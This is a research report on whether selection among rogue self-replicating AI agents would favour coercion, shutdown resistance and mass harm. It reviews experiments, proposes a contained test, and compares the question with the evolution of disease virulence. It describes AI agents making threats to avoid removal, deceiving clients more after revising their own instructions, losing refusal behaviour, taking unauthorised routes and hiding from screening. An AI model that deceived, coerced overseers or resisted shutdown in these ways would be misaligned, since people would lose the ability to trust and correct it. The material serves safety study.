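| Starting share of 0.1% | 0.1 | 69 weeks | 15% | Per-run rates from tests, but no variant shares |
| Starting share of 5% | 0.1 | 29 weeks | 91% | Per-run rates from tests, but no variant shares |
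| Gain from harm halved | 0.025 | 184 weeks | 4% | Never measured |
| Targeted removals tripled | 0 | Never | 1% | Never measured |
| Targeted removals quadrupled, and 0.1% of compliant agents turn harm-willing each week | −0.05 | Never; levels off near 2% | 2% | Never measured |
| 5% of harm-willing agents lose the disposition each week | 0.1 | Never; approaches 50% | 11% | Never measured |
| One sweep removes 90% of all agents, and threats can't stop it | 0.1 | 46 weeks | 65% of a population a tenth the size | Not needed for the share |

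## Checking the calculation against experiments with evolving agents

No published experiment appears to have tracked whether a tendency to coerce people or resist shutdown spreads among agents that can inherit it. But several teams have bred language-model agents for other traits or let agents rewrite their own instructions. Their results help test other parts of the calculation, such as how quickly selection can change a population and how much the population would change without selection.

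### Selection on inherited instructions

Pilgrim and colleagues, whose simulated market appeared earlier in this report as an example of correlated traits, ran the clearest of these experiments. Each population had 20 agents, which all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. If its balance fell below zero, the researchers' program removed it and picked one of the five most profitable survivors as a parent. Claude then rewrote the parent's prompt for the replacement.

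In one market, agents also paid one unit for every token they produced. The average agent used 309 tokens in the first round, so at that rate it would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. Agents that wrote less lasted longer and were more likely to become parents. By the last round, average use had fallen to 160 tokens. Accuracy had also fallen, from 37 to 10 per cent, although agents were neither paid nor charged for it. The evolved prompts included instructions not to show any working, such as "You are a silent calculator".

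In the other market, tokens were free but each wrong answer cost 500 units. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent.

The agents had no information about the payments or the bankruptcies, received no feedback and had no memory. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the rules either. The populations therefore changed without any agent planning it, which the argument about harm assumes is possible.

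They also changed quickly. About 50 agents per run went bankrupt in the market that charged for tokens, or two and a half for each of the 20 places, compared with fewer than 20 in the other market. Boudry's thousands or millions of rounds are clearly unnecessary when agents already differ and a single rewrite can greatly change what they do.

The experiment gives no direct evidence that selection would favour threats, because getting sums wrong is very different from threatening people. But a rogue population would also be short of computing power. If agents use tokens to consider whether an action might hurt somebody, those that skip this step would need less computing power and might leave more copies. Nobody seems to have tested whether pressure to save tokens makes agents less careful in this way.

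### Separating selection from biased rewriting

Rewriting can change a population even without selection. If Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, they will grow more elaborate over the generations whichever agents survive. In the Price equation from the previous section, this is the effect of imperfect inheritance. Researchers can estimate it with a neutral control, which keeps the copying and rewriting but removes any link between an agent's behaviour and its survival.

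In the neutral condition, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen parents. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per problem | Founders with surviving descendants | Largest founder's share of the final population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 | 47% |
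| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 | 32% |

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule out that Claude's rewriting of prompts favoured accuracy. If it did, selection for low token use had to overcome that bias, and was stronger than the fall to 10 per cent suggests. The same bias could explain part of the rise to 94 per cent in the other market, though probably less than 29 points of it, because Claude rewrote far fewer prompts there.

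The neutral condition also shows how much a lineage can grow by luck. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, the whole final population descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. But even when agents were removed at random, the most successful founder's descendants made up about a third of the final population on average. So if a harm-willing lineage grew from one agent in 20 to a third of a population this small, its growth would not be evidence that harm had helped it.

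An experiment on harm might have the opposite bias if a safety-trained model softened the threatening instructions it rewrote. Without a neutral control, researchers could mistake the softening for selection against harm.

### Selection for cooperation

An older experiment illustrates the problem. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play the Donor Game, in which one agent gives some of its resources to another, who receives twice that amount. The group grows rich if everyone gives generously, but each agent can gain by keeping its resources while others give. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each model.

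Under the same rule, that the richest agents survive, cooperation rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but declined slightly with GPT-4o, as measured by average resources. The decline occurred in all five GPT-4o runs, while only three of the five Claude runs succeeded.

Donors could see how generous a recipient had recently been and how generous that recipient's own partners had been, so a selfish agent risked receiving less. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only the recipient's most recent donation, cooperation grew less among the Claude agents. Rogue agents face a similar disadvantage from detection, because selfishness brings less benefit when others can see it and respond.

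The outcome also seemed to depend on how generous the first generation was. In Claude's three successful runs, the first generation gave away 50 to 54 per cent of its resources on average. In the two failures, it gave 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation collapses below a threshold. If so, the previous section's formula is too simple for this kind of behaviour, because in that formula the starting share affects only how long a change takes. When the benefit of a behaviour depends on how many others do it, the starting share can also determine whether the behaviour spreads or disappears. Coercion could work like this if, for example, a few threats frightened technicians but hundreds led them to ignore all threats.

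But selection may not explain the results. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that a bias in how new agents rewrote those strategies could have produced both trends, and they ran no control without selection.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) provides some evidence from newer models. These models wrote complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The strategies then competed in a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in which members of a population die one at a time and each is replaced by a copy of another. More successful members are more likely to be copied. The study found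 a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

Selection therefore doesn't always favour the most selfish agents, but agents that cooperate with each other can still harm people. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents working for different companies could cooperate to fix prices.

### Models that produce their own offspring

In those experiments, the researchers' software did the copying. For *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built tiny language models (at most 1.2 million parameters) that took a larger part in producing their offspring. Each model memorised the text of a short program. When prompted, it wrote the text out, and running the program trained a new model on that same text. Any mistakes in the parent's copy became mutations.

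Hintze started one population with a deliberately poor copier. Each of the 100 members had a fixed amount of computing, so using less of it for training let a member produce more offspring, and copying accurately meant that more of them worked. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. Two mutations accounted for most of the improvement.

The parts of the program that selection didn't act on decayed. One lineage carried 100 facts that did nothing to help it replicate. It could answer all 100 questions about them at the start, but only 84 after 300 steps. Instructions that restrain a rogue agent could decay in the same way if agents rewrote them for each copy and restraint brought no advantage. Harm could then become more common even if it didn't help agents replicate.

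Hintze also tested models that copied their own weights with small random changes. Twelve populations independently evolved to copy their weights exactly, because changed copies were more likely to fail. Hintze concludes that evolution may limit itself in this way. But exact copying only stops new variants from appearing, and selection can still act on differences that already exist.

These models did nothing resembling coercion, and the method doesn't yet scale to capable agents. Hintze had a real language model with 0.6 billion parameters teach a new model from its own output. After about two days on a data-centre processor, the new model's benchmark performance exceeded chance by only about a third as much as its parent's.

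Two other simulations combine language-model agents with reproduction. In Pasichnyk (2026), *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, 16 agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet lived in a small grid world. They attacked each other 76 and 85 times in two runs where food was fairly easy to find. There were no attacks in a single run where they could also reproduce, but Pasichnyk had also changed the map, the number of turns and the available actions. The three offspring inherited attributes such as strength and speed, but not strategies, so aggression could not evolve.

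*TerraLingua* (2026) gives its agents lasting personality traits, limited lifespans and the ability to reproduce. It reports cooperative norms and attempts at government, but it mainly studies how agents build a shared culture, not whether hostile agents leave more descendants.

### Agents that revise themselves

Agents can also change in ways other than selection among copies. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their own instructions after competing for contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's business. Each agent had a private profile with its true abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played the client and saw only what the agents said. A second copy of GPT-4o compared the agents' statements with their profiles and counted the false claims.

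After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and revised its instructions once. The table gives results for agents that had no instructions about deception.

| Model | Bids won, before and after | Turns containing deception, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 64% to 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% to 44% | 52% to 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% to 40% | 36% to 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 54% to 70% |
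| Kimi K2 | 2% to 32% | 44% to 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% to 20% | 40% to 60% |

The revision made all six models more deceptive, and they won more often. But at the start they were already lying at least once in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions.

It is less clear that deception caused the wins. When GPT-5 was permitted to deceive before any revision, the share of its turns containing deception rose to 78 per cent, but it won only 8 per cent of bids. After revision without such permission, it again deceived in 78 per cent of its turns, and it won 48 per cent of bids. The revised agent may have won more often because it told better lies or because it wrote better bids.

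In another condition, the researchers told agents to aim for honesty when they revised their instructions. Gemini then won every bid, but the auditor still counted more than five deceptive claims per session from Gemini and Kimi, compared with about 3.7 after revision without guidance. The condition therefore doesn't compare honest agents with dishonest ones, so it doesn't prove that honesty can win.

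Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can displace it. Their experiment can't establish this, because it had no population in which successful agents left more copies. Agents in the "neutral" condition received no guidance about honesty, but they still learned from winning and losing, so that condition isn't a neutral control. The client also couldn't check any claims and nobody punished lies, so the experiment leaves out penalties that could make deception a losing strategy.

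Self-revision is still relevant to rogue agents because it can change their behaviour without one variant slowly replacing another. The researchers found that when Gemini revised itself without guidance, it explicitly chose deception in its reflections in 80 per cent of turns. An agent that reasons this way could adopt a harmful method after one defeat and pass the revised instructions to its copies.

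Agents can also become less safe while learning something harmless. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an agent that solved software problems for three rounds and kept notes on useful strategies. With these notes, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell by 45 per cent, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. No agents competed, so the notes, rather than selection, caused the change.

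### Training for approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed models' weights instead of their instructions. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers chose between two versions of each message, and El and Zou trained each model on the versions the majority preferred. By their count, harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm.

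The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent under one of the two training methods. Other increases were large only in relative terms. For example, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57 per cent under the other method, from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent of pitches.

Harm and success didn't always rise together. After that 57 per cent rise, readers preferred the trained Qwen's pitches to the original model's in only 50.08 per cent of comparisons. Llama's posts became slightly more popular while the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages. Some of the increase in harm could therefore come from the extra training itself rather than from selecting messages that readers preferred.

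### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | What is passed on | What counts as success | Control for change without selection | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Rewritten prompts | Avoiding bankruptcy and making a profit | Random removal and copying | Wrong answers |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies based on those of survivors | Resources after 12 rounds | None | Withholding donations |
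| Hintze, main population | Program text | Number of working offspring | None, though unselected text drifted in separate lineages | None |
| Ying and colleagues | An agent's revised instructions | Winning bids | None | False claims to a client |
| El and Zou | Trained weights | Approval from simulated readers | None | Misleading or harmful messages |

The experiments with the most relevant harms, by Ying and colleagues and by El and Zou, had no population under selection. The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues had a population, inheritance and a proper control, but measured only arithmetic mistakes. A direct test could use the same design to measure willingness to harm, with a different threat to survival.

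### A direct test of the argument

The test would run in a contained simulation with fictional companies, technicians and secrets. The researchers' own program would do all the copying, so no agent would need access to its weights or to a real network. Hintze's precautions would be a good minimum: no network access, no permission to start other programs, and a separate directory for each model.

All 200 agents would run the same model, but 20 would start with instructions that made them harm-willing and 180 with instructions that made them compliant. Before the first round, researchers would test each variant many times in the same confrontation to check that the difference was stable. They would also need to match the variants for skill and persistence, or include persistent and less persistent versions of both. Otherwise, harm-willing agents might spread only because they tried harder.

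In each round, simulated technicians would try to remove every agent, with the difficulty set so that about half of the compliant ones survived. Agents could hide, move to a spare machine, negotiate or make threats. Unlike the models in the original blackmail test, they would have to find out for themselves who was trying to remove them and what that person feared. Each survivor would then make a copy that inherited its instructions and notes, and random removals would keep the population at 200.

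There would be four conditions. The predictions in the table start from a share of 10 per cent and use the earlier figures for the more capable blackmailer, whose threats gave it a 14 per cent advantage before defenders traced anyone. The prediction for targeted eradication is based on defenders tracing and removing half of the surviving senders.

| Condition | Which agents are removed | Predicted harm-willing share after 25 rounds |
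|---|---|---|
| Neutral control | Half of all agents, at random | 10% on average |
| Shutdown attempts only | Those that fail to avoid removal | About 75% |
| Indiscriminate eradication | Those that fail to avoid removal, then others at random in response to threats | About 75% |
| Targeted eradication | Those that fail to avoid removal, then agents traced through their threats | Below 1% |

Both kinds of eradication should involve the same number of extra removals, so that any difference in results comes from which agents the defenders choose. The neutral control should use the same rewriting process as the other conditions.

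The population has to be large enough for the effect of selection to stand out from chance. With 200 agents, random removal alone would typically move the harm-willing share about 10 percentage points in either direction over 25 rounds. Ten runs per condition would be plenty to distinguish a harm-willing share of 75 per cent from one of 10 per cent. But if harm gave agents an advantage of only 1 per cent, the predicted share would be about 12.5 per cent, and researchers would need nearly 300 runs per condition for a good chance of detecting the difference. Twenty agents, as in the arithmetic experiment, would be far too few. If two of them were harm-willing, randomly removing half the population would eliminate both in the first round about 24 per cent of the time.

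Besides counting variants, researchers should save the founders and put them through the same confrontations as their final descendants, since the variants' instructions could change during the experiment. This comparison would help distinguish a stronger tendency to do harm from a change in circumstances.

For each threat, the researchers could also record how many removals it prevented, how many copies the agent gained from it and how many agents the defenders traced because of it. These are the gains and losses per harmful act in the previous section's formula.

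*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that safety screening could reward concealment. The targeted condition could do the same, so it needs especially close observation. To test for this, the researchers should see everything, while the simulated defenders see only what victims report. If reported threats fell while unreported theft rose, that would suggest the defenders were selecting for concealment.

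The main weakness of such a test is that a language model playing a technician may give in to threats more or less readily than a person would. Researchers should vary how often threats succeed and how often victims report them, and find the point at which the share of agents willing to harm stops growing. They should also repeat the test with different wording, because mentioning a game sharply reduced GPT-4o's attacks in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation. If the share didn't grow even when threats often succeeded and nobody traced the senders, the most likely explanation would be that hiding and moving worked at least as well as threats.

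## Judging how severe the favoured harm would be

Even if agents that make threats outgrew the rest in such a test, agents willing to kill thousands of people might still do badly, because beyond some point causing more harm may bring an agent more trouble without any further benefit.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, predicts that the most successful copies will be those that evade detection, earn money efficiently and resist interference. It doesn't list mass killing, although an agent could try to resist interference by killing the people who interfere.

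### What mass killing would gain and cost

A replicator needs computers, and killing a computer's owner doesn't make the computer easier to run on. A commenter in the online discussion *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. That guess is about an AI capable of taking over the world. A rogue replicator on hijacked machines would have even less use for the extra resources, because it couldn't hold on to them.

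The disadvantages would be much larger. Mass killing would provoke the most determined eradication effort that governments could organise, and it would damage the infrastructure the agents run on. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that AI systems need electricity from a grid and that people run its power plants. If everyone suddenly died, the AI would probably stop running. A much smaller disaster could also hurt the agents if it killed repair crews or stopped deliveries of spare parts.

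*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that, without highly advanced nanotechnology, an AI would have to take over a country and build robots to replace human workers before it could kill everyone. An agent that could do this would no longer be hiding on other people's servers, and selection among rogue replicators would have little influence on what it did next.

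### How selection could still lead to deaths

Threats work better if people believe them. Suppose victims give in to 10 per cent of threats from agents that only bluff, and to 30 per cent from agents that have carried out earlier threats. Selection could then favour agents that sometimes kill. But victims would have to be able to tell the two kinds apart, and a bluffer could easily claim to be the more violent kind. A threat to kill everyone is also weak because an agent would gain nothing by carrying it out.

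Killing defenders is harder to turn into an advantage, because few removals would depend on a single person, as the removal in the cancelled-alert experiment did. If an agent killed enough police and technicians to weaken removal everywhere, compliant replicators would benefit as much as the killer's own variant. That variant would gain an advantage over them only if the agent killed people who were hunting it in particular. Selection might therefore favour a few targeted killings in rare circumstances, but this reasoning doesn't extend to random killing.

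Indifference is a more likely cause of deaths. An agent that takes over a hospital's computers gains no extra processing power if patients die. If checking what a computer is for adds six minutes to a one-hour replication, agents that skip the check copy themselves 10 per cent faster, whether or not they want anyone dead. Scientific American reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, is concerned that agents from several developers have repeatedly taken unauthorised routes when these looked useful. That is some evidence of the carelessness assumed here, although taking an unauthorised route is much less serious than causing deaths.

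A disposition could also extend beyond the situations in which it helped an agent, as the emergent-misalignment experiments suggest. Agents selected for blackmail might become more willing to kill, even if killing never helped them replicate. None of the experiments described so far tested this. Selection would work against the extra violence if it got agents caught, so it would last only if it was closely tied to a trait that helped them replicate.

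### The virulence trade-off

Biologists have studied a similar problem in disease, where they call the harm a parasite does to its host virulence. Anderson and May (1982) argued that parasites need not evolve to be harmless if the processes that harm the host also help the parasite spread. Many had once assumed that they would, because a parasite that kills its host loses its home. Anderson and May concluded that evolution could take many paths, with many endpoints.

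Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, explain the reasoning with a standard model of epidemics. In a simple version, the number of new infections that one infected host causes is

*R*₀ = β(δ) ÷ (γ + δ)

Here δ is the rate at which the infection kills hosts, γ is the rate at which they recover, and β(δ) is the number of new infections per day, which depends on how virulent the strain is. A more virulent strain causes more new infections per day but has fewer days to spread.

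The figures in the table are invented. Hosts recover at a rate of 0.1 a day. More virulent strains are more infectious, but each equal increase in virulence adds less infectiousness than the last.

| Strain | New infections per day | Average days infectious | Total new infections | Share of hosts killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.33 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 17% |
| Intermediate | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
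| Severe | 1.67 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 83% |

The intermediate strain wins, although it kills half its hosts. If infectiousness rose in proportion to virulence, the deadliest possible strain would win. The trade-off therefore leads to moderate harm only if extra harm brings diminishing benefits.

### Rabbits and the myxoma virus

The best-known example is the myxoma virus, which scientists released in Australia in 1950 to control rabbits. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues report in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (2022) that the original strain killed 99.8 per cent of infected rabbits, usually in 10 to 12 days. Mosquitoes and fleas carry the virus from the skin of one rabbit to another, so a rabbit that lives longer has more time to pass it on.

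Slightly milder strains of myxoma virus took over within two years. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that they still killed 90 to 99 per cent of infected rabbits. Between 1951 and 1980, most strains killed 60 to 95 per cent, and the rabbits typically survived for 17 to 28 days. The virus did not become harmless, because rabbits' immune systems could control the mildest strains, as *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains.

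Meanwhile the rabbits evolved resistance, and the virus changed again. By the 1990s, some strains killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original had. When Kerr and colleagues gave five strains from 2012 to rabbits with no resistance, three killed every rabbit. They killed in a new way, by collapsing the immune system, so their death rates aren't strictly comparable with those of the early strains. Even so, the later strains are a clear reason not to assume that the first decline was permanent.

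### Do viruses become less lethal?

Boudry expects feral AI to fall short of catastrophe partly because viruses often become less lethal over time. It is defensible to say this happens often, but it is not a general rule. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* says that experiments have not confirmed a universal trend towards harmlessness.

The myxoma virus at first killed nearly every rabbit it infected, so its death rate could hardly have risen. A parasite that starts below the level of virulence at which it spreads best should become more harmful. The argument about selection among AI agents also starts from a low level of harm, with a population in which most agents do little. If some coercion helps agents copy themselves, the comparison with disease predicts that harm will increase to the level that helps them most.

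Kun and colleagues report that HIV became less virulent in Uganda, stayed about the same in Switzerland, and became more virulent in Italy, the United States and the Netherlands. Smallpox became deadlier over the centuries. They also note that if a disease kills its hosts only after they have stopped being infectious, the deaths don't reduce its spread. An AI agent could similarly cause deaths long after it had copied itself elsewhere, and defenders who then traced the harm would find a machine the agent had already left.

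### Marek's disease

Marek's disease, a viral infection of chickens, used to kill few birds, but its modern strains can kill every unvaccinated bird in a flock. Vaccines keep infected chickens alive but don't stop them from spreading the virus. *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) tested whether this protection helps the deadliest strains spread.

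Researchers infected vaccinated and unvaccinated chickens and housed them with healthy, unvaccinated birds. Unvaccinated chickens with either of the two deadliest strains died within ten days, before infecting any of their companions. Vaccinated chickens with the same strains lived for 30 days or more and infected all of their companions, which then died.

Read and colleagues therefore show that vaccination can keep strains in circulation that would otherwise kill their hosts too quickly to spread. They say they have not shown that vaccines made the disease deadlier in the first place. *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution* suggests another cause, the large, crowded flocks in which farmers began keeping chickens in the early 1960s. The disease had already become more severe before the first vaccine came into use in 1970.

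The effect of vaccination also depends on the strain and on how much virus a bird receives. *Livestock disease resilience* describes later experiments in which unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill if they caught the virus from vaccinated birds than from unvaccinated ones. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, add that the theory relies heavily on one form of trade-off. Marek's disease is good evidence that protecting hosts can remove a limit on virulence, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

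### What plays the part of the host

An AI agent's host is the computer it runs on, along with the electricity, network connections and human labour that keep the computer working. A person the agent blackmails is not its host.

| In a disease | For an AI replicator |
|---|---|
| Host | A computer and everything that keeps it running |
| Transmission | Copying to another computer |
| Death of the host | The computer or its power supply fails |
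| Recovery | The owner removes the agent |
| People avoid someone who looks ill | Defenders respond to harm they notice |

An agent can therefore ruin or even kill a person without damaging its own host. The risk of losing the host does little to limit such harm, so any limit has to come mainly from defenders.

In *Death is overrated*, Kennedy (2023) argues that something similar is true of many diseases. If a virus kills almost none of its hosts, a mutation that makes it 1 per cent more infectious should spread even if it also kills about 1 per cent of them. A slightly more infectious common-cold virus could then spread even if it were as deadly as Covid-19, yet no such variant ever has. Kennedy thinks that detection often limits severity more than the death of hosts does. If an illness that lasts five days makes the average patient stay at home for one of them, the virus loses about a fifth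 of its opportunities to spread and would have to become 25 per cent more infectious to make up for this (1 ÷ 0.8). In one study he cites, people with flu-like symptoms during the 2009 pandemic reduced their daily contacts by 75 per cent.

The myxoma virus and Marek's disease are exceptions, because they kill so many hosts and because rabbits and chickens can do little to avoid infection. Human defenders can do a great deal against rogue AI, so Kennedy's account is the closer parallel. It suggests that the limit on openly harmful behaviour would be well below mass killing, at whatever level led defenders to hunt the responsible variant effectively. This limit would not apply to harm that defenders couldn't trace to a variant.

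The other important difference is that AI replicators would share much of their host. When a lethal myxoma strain kills a rabbit, it loses that rabbit, while milder strains in other rabbits keep spreading. If a rogue variant brought down a power grid, compliant agents in the same region would lose their computers too. Like an indiscriminate sweep, the damage would shrink the population without reducing the destructive variant's share of it.

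| Effect of mass killing | Which replicators feel it | Effect on the killers' share |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer defenders | All | None |
| Failing power and networks | All in the affected area | Little or none |
| Indiscriminate eradication | All | None |
| Targeted eradication | Mainly the killers | Falls |
| Time and computing spent on the attack | The killers | Falls |

If killers make up 10 per cent of the population and their attacks reduce every replicator's growth rate by 0.3 a week, their share stays at 10 per cent. If planning the attacks and being hunted reduce the killers' own growth rate by a further 0.05 a week, their share falls to 0.8 per cent after a year. Selection acts on this second, much smaller loss because only the killers bear it.

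Dependence on human infrastructure therefore gives an agent that plans ahead a good reason not to kill everyone, but selection wouldn't reliably remove agents that ignored it. Kun and colleagues describe a similar problem in disease, where a strain that reproduces faster can beat other strains in the same host even if it shortens the host's life. The effect would be weaker if an agent's relatives ran on nearby computers, because the destructive variant would suffer more of the damage itself.

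Selection also needs repeated trials. If agents caused many local power cuts, selection could make such agents rarer, but an attack that killed most people would be over before selection could have any effect.

Marek's disease suggests how this could get worse. Backup generators, copies of data and emergency repairs protect people from sabotage, but they also keep infected computers running. If defenders restored every system after an attack without removing the agents, destructive variants could survive damage that would otherwise have destroyed their own computers. Robots able to run power plants would have a larger effect, because agents could then survive without the people they now depend on. Read and colleagues suggest adding measures that block transmission, rather than giving up vaccines. The equivalent for AI would be to keep backups but remove the agents before reconnecting the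 computers.

### The typical survivor and the rare extreme

The comparison with disease is about which strains become common, but a catastrophe might need only one agent, and that agent could be very different from the typical survivor.

Suppose there are 100,000 rogue agents, and one a week becomes willing to kill on a large scale, perhaps because somebody altered its instructions. Defenders remove such agents quickly enough that, without new ones, their number would fall by about 10 per cent a week. About ten will then exist at any time, or 0.01 per cent of the population. Selection is working against them, but 52 new ones still appear every year. If the population grew to a million and the other figures stayed in proportion, about a hundred would exist at any time, although the average agent would be no more dangerous.

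Some of the most destructive agents might also arise for reasons other than selection. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* describes the idea that severe disease is sometimes a mistake that doesn't help the parasite, for example when it infects an unusual host. People could also create extremely destructive AI agents on purpose. Bengio (2023), a leading AI researcher, lists "genocidal behavior of some humans" among the possible origins of rogue AI.

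### A fictional population of 100,000

Ånestrand (2025) imagines such a population in detail in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a work of fiction written for forecasting. It branches off from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario about rapid AI progress. In the story, the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, after a developer releases a capable open-weight model, and there are about 100,000 by November. Nobody had reported a real population of this kind by mid-October 2026.

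| Aim of the imagined agents | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 |
| Various other goals | 7% | 7,000 |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 |

Causes other than selection can explain the 3,000 destructive agents. Some come from people curious what an AI would do if told to end humanity, and others from people who want to cause harm. Some agents become destructive after someone gets past their safety training, or after they retrain themselves to remove their restraints.

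Selection in the story mostly favours the agents that earn money, because they spend their earnings on making more copies. Defenders keep the share of destructive agents small by concentrating on them, but never eliminate them because agents from the other groups keep turning destructive. This is the balance between new variants and removal described earlier. If defenders gave destructive agents a disadvantage of 10 per cent a week, about 0.3 per cent of the other agents would have to turn destructive each week to keep the share at 3 per cent. Ånestrand doesn't make this calculation, and the story assumes the 3 per cent, so the figure isn't evidence about a real population.

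### Why willingness is not enough

Even in the story, the 3,000 achieve much less than they attempt. They attack power grids, ports and water treatment plants, but most attacks fail because the agents are only about as good at hacking as human professionals. They do the most damage where defences are weak, especially in poorer countries and in disaster relief, which human attackers usually leave alone. They also contact terrorist groups, but lack the skill to help them much with weapons of mass destruction.

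An invented example shows how much skill matters. Assume that each of the 3,000 agents makes one independent attempt at a catastrophic attack.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 3,000 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |

Doubling the number of willing agents in the first row would raise the chance only from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. Making each agent a hundred times more likely to succeed would raise it to 26 per cent. If none of the agents had the necessary skill, equipment or access, adding more agents like them would not raise the chance.

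The attempts also wouldn't be independent. Agents with the same weights would tend to make the same mistakes, so 3,000 failures might provide little more information than a few. But if one agent found a method that worked, it could share that method with the others.

Physical obstacles could slow down even a capable agent. Later in the story, a terrorist organisation uses a stronger stolen model to develop a biological weapon, but poor laboratory equipment means the work still takes several months. A pandemic begins in August 2027, but Ånestrand leaves open whether the terrorists or careless researchers caused it. The most capable rogue AI in the story eventually negotiates a settlement with humanity because both sides fear mutual destruction. This ending is consistent with the argument that a planning agent would avoid mass killing, but it is weak evidence because it is fictional.

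Evidence about real models' capabilities goes out of date quickly. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that METR's researchers did not think any of the models in a 2026 assessment could hide evidence of going rogue on a larger scale. Developers have since released stronger models. In Ånestrand's story, the stolen model becomes widely available within a month of its first use in cyberwarfare, then quickly replaces most existing rogue agents. A replacement like that could make the destructive agents in a population far more dangerous in a short time, even if no more agents became willing to kill.
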